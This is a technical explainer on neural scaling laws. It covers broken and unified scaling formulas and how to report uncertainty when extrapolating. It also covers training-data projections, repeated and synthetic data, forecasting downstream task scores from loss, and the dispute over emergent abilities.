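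Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such cases, borrowed from astrophysics. With one bend it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

Here y is the error and x is the quantity that grows, such as data or model size. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and d is the value of x where the curve bends. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1, so y − a is a straight line with slope −c₀ on logarithmic axes. Well above d, the bracket contributes a further factor of about x^(−c₁), so the slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁). Smaller values of f make the bend sharper. Each extra bend adds another bracket and three more constants.

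Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four older ones to the smaller runs in a public collection and used them to predict the larger ones. Their formula was the most accurate on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image-classification tasks, where the next best formula led on 14%. For one network that had to recognise bird species from ten examples each, its typical error was about 2%, compared with 9% for a power law with a floor. But the fitted points in these tests generally included the region around a bend. The results therefore show that the formula can continue a curve after a bend has begun to appear, which is much easier than predicting a bend.

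The successor formula, from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), handles several quantities at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. It can also represent settings that help up to a point and then hurt. On the original Chinchilla runs, its typical error for held-out loss was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. On transformers trained with a constant learning rate, its error was 0.8%, compared with 7.2%. It gave the best extrapolation on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks, though most of the alternatives in that comparison were simplified versions of the same formula.

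A more flexible formula is not always better, because the extra constants that let it follow real bends in the data also let it follow noise. In an independent test, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used the 2022 formula to predict benchmark scores from loss. The formula did worse than a simple S-shaped curve on six of ten groups of tasks.

### Whether a bend can be foreseen

The one-bend formula shows why a forecaster is unlikely to see a bend coming. Suppose the slope of the reducible loss steepens from −0.05 to −0.15 at some size d, so that c₁ is 0.1. At a tenth of that size, a very gradual bend (f = 1) lowers the reducible loss by 1% compared with a straight line, which careful measurements might just detect. A sharp bend (f = 0.2) lowers it by 0.00002% at the same size, which no realistic experiment could measure, and by only 0.06% at half of d, which would take extraordinary precision to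 measure. Yet at a hundred times d, either bend leaves the reducible loss 37% below the straight line.

Caballero and colleagues (2026) tested the limit with a puzzle called sparse parity. A network sees strings of 40 bits and has to learn whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even, without being told which four. Its error shows no visible improvement for the first few hundred training steps, then drops. The unified formula extrapolated this behaviour accurately from points that were each averaged over more than 100 runs.

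The group then repeated the exercise with noiseless simulated data that followed the formula exactly. Extrapolating accurately past a bend still required fitted points close enough to it. They give no general rule for how close the points must be, and real data, with noise and an unknown formula, can only make the task harder. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate past a bend only once it has begun to show in the data.

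Earlier systems can help a little, since a bend that appeared in many of them may well appear in the next. Learned predictors use this idea. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a network with 19.5 million parameters on the histories of 144 language-model training runs, rather than fitting a formula chosen in advance. From the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts test scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, it was off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given the true future loss. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves.

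The network also gives a range for each prediction. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%. The network outperformed the formulas on unfamiliar model families too, including models with up to 12 billion parameters, though it had trained on none above 1 billion. The S-shaped and bent formulas had about four times as much error on those families as on repeat runs of familiar models. But the network always had data from the start of the large run, which a developer deciding whether to begin that run does not have.

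### Reporting an extrapolation

Most methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best curve, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. A reader who has to spend money based on the forecast also needs an interval around it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, show how to calculate one for a power law without a floor.

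Researchers used small training runs to predict which of more than 40 proposed changes would improve models that recommend films or predict clicks on advertisements. They trained each changed model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, fitted a line on logarithmic axes and calculated the probability that the change would help at full scale. If model and data shrink together, the five small runs use 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.55 of the compute of a full run. The researchers accepted a change if it had more than a 90% chance of lowering the loss by over 1%.

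Some rankings reversed between small and full scale, as Cortes and colleagues had warned in 1993 could happen. Adding film genres to the prompts of a recommender based on the language model Llama made it worse at small scale but better at full scale, and the fitted curves predicted this reversal.

For a straight line with two constants and n runs, a 95% interval for the logarithm of the loss at full scale is

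$$\hat y \pm t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(u_\star-\bar u)^2}{\sum_j (u_j-\bar u)^2}},$$

where ŷ is the line's prediction, σ̂ the typical scatter of the runs around the line, and t a multiplier that grows when there are few runs. With five runs it is 3.18. If the scatter is 0.2% and only the amount of data varies, the five scales above give an interval of about ±1.0% at full scale. Chen and colleagues leave out the 1 under the square root, which stands for the random variation of the final run itself. Without it the interval shrinks to ±0.7%, which describes the average of many full-scale runs better than it describes the one a developer will pay for.

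The interval assumes that the straight line continues. At 100 times the largest fitted scale, the same formula gives only ±2.7%, because it accounts for scatter around the line but not for a possible bend or an unknown floor. Chen and colleagues found one case where the assumption failed, in which the losses of a small model, Qwen-0.5B, no longer followed a power law when they added genres to its prompts. A forecaster can include some of this uncertainty by fitting several plausible formulas, with and without a shared floor, and reporting the spread of their predictions.

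A report should therefore give the distance extrapolated next to the interval, separately for parameters, data and compute. In the experiments of Lourie and colleagues, the test model had 8 times the parameters of the largest fitted model and about 64 times the compute. Using 34-million-parameter runs to plan a 70-billion-parameter model means extrapolating to about 2,000 times the parameter count, and success at 8 times is weak evidence that the curve will hold that far.

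The held-out test should extrapolate by about the same factor as the real forecast. If the planned run is 100 times larger than the team's largest run so far, they can fit the curve to runs at most a hundredth the size of that largest run and check whether it predicts the result. They have to fix the formula and the rules for excluding runs beforehand, because a held-out result used to choose between formulas becomes part of the fit. Even a successful test doesn't show that the curve holds beyond the largest run.

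The report also has to include which hyperparameters the team varied at each size, over what ranges, and how many configurations they tried. A plot of the best loss against the number of configurations tried shows whether the loss had levelled off by the end of the search. If it was still improving at the smallest size, the fitted slope is probably too steep.

Lourie and colleagues derive a way to divide runs among model sizes that gives most runs to the small models and most compute to the large ones, whose measurements influence the forecast most. With four sizes, each needing four times as much compute per run as the one before, the largest size gets about 0.8 times as many runs as the second largest and 3.2 times the compute. They have not yet tried this plan in practice.

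## Projecting how much training data is needed

A loss forecast for a planned model assumes that its developer can find enough training data. The number of tokens follows from the compute budget C once the developer has chosen how many tokens to use per parameter. Calling that ratio r and substituting N = D/r into C = 6ND gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{r\,C}{6}}.$$

The usual planning rule, based on the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, is 20 training tokens per parameter (r = 20). The data needed then grows as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute requires 10 times the data. For 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule gives 4.6 trillion tokens and a model with 229 billion parameters.

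### Why developers train past the optimum

Many developers use far more than 20 training tokens per parameter because smaller models take less compute to run. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples is trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. Training it takes 2.6 × 10²⁴ more FLOP than training the 186-billion-parameter model that would reach the same loss, but it uses about 2.3 × 10¹¹ fewer FLOP for every token it generates. These savings exceed the extra training compute after about 11 trillion generated tokens.

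*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. At that rate, a popular service produces 11 trillion tokens in about three months.

The choice of r can matter as much to a data projection as the compute budget:

| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 trillion tokens | 14 trillion | 46 trillion |
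| 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 46 trillion | 145 trillion | 460 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 410 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 4,100 trillion |

For a fixed amount of compute, going from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter raises the data requirement tenfold, as much as a hundredfold increase in compute does at a fixed ratio. The smallest Llama 3 model has a ratio near 2,000, with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually choose lower ratios for their largest models, where the extra training is most expensive.

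### How much text there is

Villalobos and his colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI start from the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion web pages, though it could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to some 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

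*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024 revision) adjusts its estimate of the stock of web text for quality and repetition. Studies of data filtering suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without hurting the model much. The paper also assumes that training on the same text several times multiplies the effective stock by three to five. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Perhaps 100 trillion of those are distinct tokens, and the rest are repeats. A forecaster who adds a further allowance for repetition to the 300 trillion counts the same gain twice.

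The group combined two projections of demand. One continues the historical growth in dataset size, about 2.4 times a year, from 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other forecasts compute and applies the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Together they give 2028 as the median year in which a single training run would use the whole stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. If developers used 100 tokens per parameter, this would happen about a year earlier. Beam, the 2026 model from the section on compute, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, less than half the amount expected from the historical trend for that year. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because developers of the largest models often keep their dataset sizes secret.

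The supply estimate has been less stable than the demand estimate. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that developers would run out by 2024. Two years later the estimate was thirty times larger, mostly because of new findings that carefully filtered web text works better for training than collections of books and papers, and that repeating data does little harm.

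The latest revision, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and raises the estimated growth of datasets to 2.7 times a year. It projects that the largest training runs could exhaust public human-written text before 2030. It does not project an overall shortage of data, because images, video and audio might multiply the stock by ten or more. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that they would only triple it. Such estimates depend on an assumed exchange rate, such as 30 tokens for an image or a second of video, and nobody has shown that 30 tokens of video lower a model's loss on text as much as 30 tokens of text do.

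A developer who runs out of text can also train a larger model on the same text. In Hoffmann's formula, this shrinks the model-size term toward zero but leaves the data term unchanged, so the loss levels off. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the total gain is equivalent to about 100 times more compute.

### Why repeated tokens need their own formula

One pass through a dataset is an *epoch*. The standard loss formula treats every token as new, so it predicts the same loss for ten epochs on 1 billion tokens as for one epoch on 10 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured the error by fitting the formula to single-epoch runs and using it to predict multi-epoch runs. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the gap grew as a power law in the number of repetitions. It grew faster for larger models and smaller datasets.

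The first widely used correction came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number,

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right),$$

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs and R* a fitted constant. Each epoch adds less than the one before, and D′ can never exceed U(1 + R*). Earlier advice had been to avoid repetition, but the group found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as fresh data. This is one of the findings behind Epoch AI's larger estimate of the stock.

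The formula implies that extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. Real models *overfit*, meaning they start to memorise their training text and their loss on other text rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues observed this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and noted that Muennighoff's group had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

Bryant and Liu give overfitting its own term. With D still standing for all the tokens processed, repeats included, their formula is

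$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + c\,\frac{N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}.$$

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the prediction between E and L₀. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. More epochs reduce the second term but leave the third unchanged. Any fixed dataset therefore has a best model size, and a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. L is the lowest loss reached during training, so the formula applies when the developer stops before overfitting makes the model worse, or goes back to a copy saved before that point.

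To test it, Bryant and Liu varied model size, unique data and training length separately in four settings: handwritten digits, photographs, a physics simulation and short children's stories. The digit networks had 13,000 to 74 million parameters and trained on 10 to 60,000 images. With all 60,000 images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters. The story models had up to 29 million parameters and trained on some datasets about 5,000 times.

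Together with the five published sets of language-model runs mentioned earlier, this made nine datasets. Holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data gave 18 tests, and their formula was the most accurate in 16. On Muennighoff's runs, the errors were:

| Formula | Runs with the most compute | Runs with the most unique data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.3% | 10.9% |
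| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Bryant and Liu | 6.0% | 4.6% |

The new formula's record is weaker for repeated text than for scaling in general. Only one of the five published sets, Muennighoff's, contains repeats. On the heavily repeated children's stories, one of the two tests the new formula lost, it missed the high-compute runs by 18%, compared with 8% for Muennighoff's formula.

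### The same budget with fresh and repeated data

Suppose a developer has 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 33 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. That is enough to train 450 million parameters on 17.4 billion tokens. In Bryant and Liu's fit to Muennighoff's runs, E is 2.114 and L₀ is 10.825. At this model size and training length, the first two parts of h are 0.090 and 0.011, and the overfitting part is

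$$0.032 \times \left(\frac{0.795}{U}\right)^{0.852},$$

with U in billions of tokens. If the developer has 4.35 billion unique tokens and uses each four times, the overfitting part is 0.0075, h is 0.1085, and

$$L = 2.114 + 8.711 \times \frac{0.1085}{1.1085} = 2.97.$$

The last column of the table gives the amount of fresh text that would produce the same loss.

| Unique tokens | Epochs | Predicted loss | Equivalent fresh tokens |
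|---|---|---|---|
| 17.4 billion | 1 | 2.93 | 17.4 billion |
| 4.35 billion | 4 | 2.97 | 12.1 billion |
| 0.795 billion | 22 | 3.14 | 4.8 billion |

Counting every token as new would give a loss of 2.93 in all three cases. Training for four epochs raises the loss by only 0.04 nats, although repeated tokens are worth on average just 59% as much as fresh ones. Loss falls so slowly with data that losing almost a third of the effective tokens barely raises it.

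Scarce data also make the best model smaller. With unlimited fresh text, the best model for this budget has about 810 million parameters and a loss of 2.88, according to the fit. With 0.795 billion unique tokens, the best model has about 450 million parameters and a loss of about 3.14. Training the 810-million-parameter model on the same limited data would give a loss of about 3.20.

The runs do not determine the overfitting term very precisely. Its fitted coefficient is 0.032, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.042. The penalty for 22 epochs could therefore be much smaller than the table suggests, and the difference for four epochs is too small for the formula to resolve reliably.

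Bryant and Liu also used their formula to divide a fixed budget between buying data and paying for compute. At the price of ordinary web text, the best plan was to train for 2.7 epochs. When each token cost 1,000 times as much, as expert-written text might, the best plan was to train a model about a twentieth the size for 1,250 epochs. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of the change is more informative than the numbers.

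### How many epochs are worthwhile

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of the value of repeated data. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They calculated the value of a repeated token from measured losses by comparing each repeated run with a single epoch on the same unique text and with a run of the same length on fresh text.

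A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value depended on the length of training. At 5 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average by the eighth epoch, while at 300 they were still worth about 0.65. Chai and Xiong summarise this as a critical number of epochs, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

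$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

This gives 6.5 epochs for the 39 tokens per parameter in the worked example. Bryant and Liu's formula, fitted to different runs, gives an average value of 0.59 after 4 epochs and 0.24 after 22, so the two studies roughly agree. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion training tokens, the critical number is about 10. A developer with 1.5 trillion unique tokens could use each ten times and get the benefit of about 8 trillion fresh ones, if the rule holds for a model nearly 200 times larger than any in the main experiments.

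The number of epochs that works best for a small model may be wrong for a large one. When Chai and Xiong kept the dataset the same, the best number fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the dataset grew with the model, the best number hardly changed. A pilot run should therefore use a dataset reduced in proportion to the model. It should also repeat the data in the same order as the planned run. Going over one portion several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though each token appeared equally often.

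Chai and Xiong also found that, with 0.5 billion unique tokens, predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Any further compute within the range they tested made the result worse.

### When compute is plentiful and data are not

That limit depends on the training recipe. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with as much compute as they could use. With a standard recipe, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, and the best loss they could reach was 3.75. They then increased *weight decay*, a setting that continually pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual value. When they retuned this and other settings for each model size, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated 3.43.

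Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked even better. The group estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as both the number of models and their size increased. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. This figure relies on extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but averaging five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the data.

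Training the five models takes a total of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each trains for 16 epochs, the group's usual choice for that size. Under the 20-token rule, one would train a 10-million-parameter model for one pass through the data, which takes about a ten-thousandth of that compute. Kim and colleagues saw similar gains when they repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but large language models use thousands of times more text than that.

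Overfitting constants measured with one training recipe can therefore be far too pessimistic for another. A forecaster who expects to repeat data heavily should retune weight decay in the small runs before fitting anything to them.

### Synthetic data

*Synthetic data* are training examples produced by a model. Kim and colleagues generated text with their best 300-million-parameter model and trained a new model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the first. According to their fitted data curve, the same improvement would take about 1.5 times as much real text. When eight models generated the text together, the new model's loss was 3.36.

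These results are the best argument for counting synthetic text as additional data, because the loss fell on human-written text that neither model had seen. Villalobos and colleagues add that synthetic data work well where a program can check the output, as in mathematics, programming and games. A proof checker or software test provides new information by showing which of the model's answers are right.

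The argument against training on unchecked synthetic text is that it contains nothing about the world beyond what the model learned from its original data. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models trained repeatedly on their own output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text, and others in which the returns shrank or became negative. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture and generating from each teacher only once.

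Adding synthetic tokens to D in the standard formula can therefore give a wrong projection, because the formula's data exponent describes fresh human text. A forecaster can instead train small models with and without the synthetic text, measure their loss on human text, and work out how many fresh human tokens would have given the same improvement. Repeating this at several model sizes shows whether the benefit shrinks as the model grows.

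## Predicting abilities from predicted loss

The standard formula predicts a loss of 1.930 nats for the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A developer who wants to know whether that model will write working code or pass an exam still has to turn the loss into a score on a *downstream task*, a test of one skill. Forecasters usually extrapolate the loss from small models, then convert it into a score with a curve fitted to the same models.

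### The two steps

For the first step, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use Hoffmann's formula with constants fitted to the *task loss*. This is the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, in bits per byte of text. The second step is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

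Here L is the task loss, b the score from guessing, a + b the highest possible score, L₀ the loss at the middle of the curve and k its steepness.

A hypothetical test has four options per question, with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, k = 20 and L₀ = 0.8. The table shows the effect if the real loss is 5% higher than forecast.

| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Real loss | Real score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
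| 1.00 | 26.3% | 1.05 | 25.5% | 0.8 points |
| 0.80 | 62.5% | 0.84 | 48.3% | 14.2 points |
| 0.60 | 98.7% | 0.63 | 97.6% | 1.1 points |

In the middle of the curve the slope is ak/4, so each 0.01 bits of loss changes the score by almost 4 points.

The flat part at the start causes a different problem, which is that chance can hide the differences between weak models. Models with losses between 1.0 and 1.2 all score between 25.0% and 26.3%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so a forecaster who has only such models cannot tell where the curve will rise or how steeply. Bhagia's group added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, partly because its small models were too weak on some tasks to determine the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead gives the small models hints, which raise their scores above chance. It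 fits one formula that predicts scores from both compute and hint level, then sets the hint level to zero to forecast how larger models will do without hints.

The second step also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the task loss leaves out. In Bhagia's tests, the model's answer is the option with the lowest loss. Suppose a larger model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% instead of 1%, but gives one wrong answer 3% instead of 0.5%. The loss on the correct answer falls by one bit, yet the larger model gets the question wrong when the smaller one got it right.

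In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the result on each test question followed training compute in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

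### Forecasts that came close

OpenAI published an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated the average log pass rate from models with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI predicted the score directly from compute, whereas Meta used the two-step method in 2024 to predict Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Bhagia and colleagues report that forecasts of that period needed small runs using at least 5% of the target model's compute.

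Bhagia and colleagues reduced the compute needed for prediction to less than 1% of what the target models used. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The larger target took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16. On four of eight tasks, including the exam questions of MMLU, both predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points.

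The largest errors for the 13-billion-parameter model were on the two ARC tests, where the predicted scores were off by 11% and 17.5% of the true value. Most of that error came from the first step, which predicted too high a loss. Forecasts also tended to be poor for tasks where a small model's task loss fluctuated near the end of its training, which a forecaster can check in advance.

Krajewski's group, at Apple, argues that two steps compound two errors and that one step is better. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it uses

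$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where C is training compute and Q the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The group fitted this to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy in one step and missed by more than 30 points on average, but they used a different formula and extrapolated about 30 times further. The Apple group also dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Its formula can therefore continue a rise that has begun, but these tests give no evidence that it can predict when one will begin.

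In 2026, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* predicted a score of 0.3837 on CORE, a collection of language tasks, for a held-out model that scored 0.3865. It forecast the loss on each of 17 selected tasks, converted each loss to a score using a separate S-curve for each task, and scaled the average score up to the full collection. Errors on individual tasks can cancel in the average.

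*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead compute can be used to forecast performance on tasks where the model has to write out its answer. The forecasts were useful when the largest model used in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

### Tasks that did not scale predictably

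Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good forecasts. They plotted scores on each task against the loss, after a transformation that should turn a regular trend into a straight line. Only 18 tasks (39%) lay close to a straight line. On each of the others, scores either fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

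The 39% is not a failure rate for the two-step method, which assumes an S-curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the plots without a numerical cut-off, and they counted a task as irregular if an S-curve described it better than a line. An S-curve is still hard to extrapolate from its flat part, and the other kinds of irregularity are a problem for either method.

The researchers also found that seemingly harmless choices, such as which text they used to measure loss, could reverse a result. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. At the same loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code, so a model trained on C4 has to be stronger in general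 to reach the same loss on code.

The test itself can also change the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores went up and down, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left one of the ten tasks out of their conclusions because one version of the testing software marked the wrong answers as correct.

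### Equal loss and equal ability

Anyone who predicts a model's abilities from its loss assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 model checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions, then changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

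Model size, context length and optimiser settings made almost no difference. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design that reads text without attention, barely moved the curve. Changing the training text moved it a long way, as these results for models with about 420 million parameters show:

| Training text | Design | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
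|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama (transformer) | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

Two Llama models, one trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, have the same average loss on general text. The FineWeb-Edu model has less than half the C4 model's loss on exam answers, but the C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Two models can have the same average loss even when their training text has made one better at predicting textbooks and the other better at predicting everyday stories.

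A loss-to-score curve fitted on one data mixture does not apply to another, so a developer who improves the mixture before the final run has to fit the curve again. Even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted the curve slightly. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can also change scores in ways that a curve fitted to pretrained models does not predict.

The finding is useful for comparing designs trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues relied on it in their 2026 study of normalisation layers, treating a lower loss as evidence of a more capable model. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not accuracy. One of their Mamba models never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, even though its loss on that test followed the curve throughout.

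### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. GPT-3's scores on a set of arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then rose sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance with about eight times the compute.

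The model size at which a jump appears depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, stayed close to chance. Better training data may explain the difference.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all n tokens are right, the score is about pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

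| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 97% | 74% | 0.3 |

The last column improves steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then shoots up. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.1% will usually score zero. (The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which the three researchers admit is false.)

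They then rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens and found steady improvement instead of a jump. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced artificial jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when the network labelled several images in a row correctly.

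A forecaster can extrapolate the per-token accuracy p, which changes smoothly, and calculate the score from it. But the calculation magnifies errors. If the forecast for p is 92% and the true value is 90%, the predicted score for a ten-token answer is 43% instead of 35%. A user who needs the whole answer to be right will still see a jump, whatever its cause.

Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether scoring could explain the jumps. On six tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which do not require a long answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, and that jumps in the LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability placed on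 the right option. They do not claim that emergent abilities are impossible.

Some jumps remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. On both measures, performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then improved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks with breaks under continuous scoring, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer's group used to screen for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a value of 8.5, below the group's threshold, although the scores plainly jump at the last step.

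Part of the MMLU jump comes from the format of the questions. Bhagia and colleagues note that when a model has to answer with a letter, the ability appears only at several billion parameters. When they instead compare the model's loss on the full text of each option, performance improves across a wide range of model sizes. A forecaster can avoid this jump by changing the format, as long as the planned use does not depend on answering with letters.

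Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that sudden jumps can also come from random variation between training runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump, a steady rise or an up-and-down pattern, depending on luck. The split remained when the group measured loss instead of right answers, so the scoring did not cause it.

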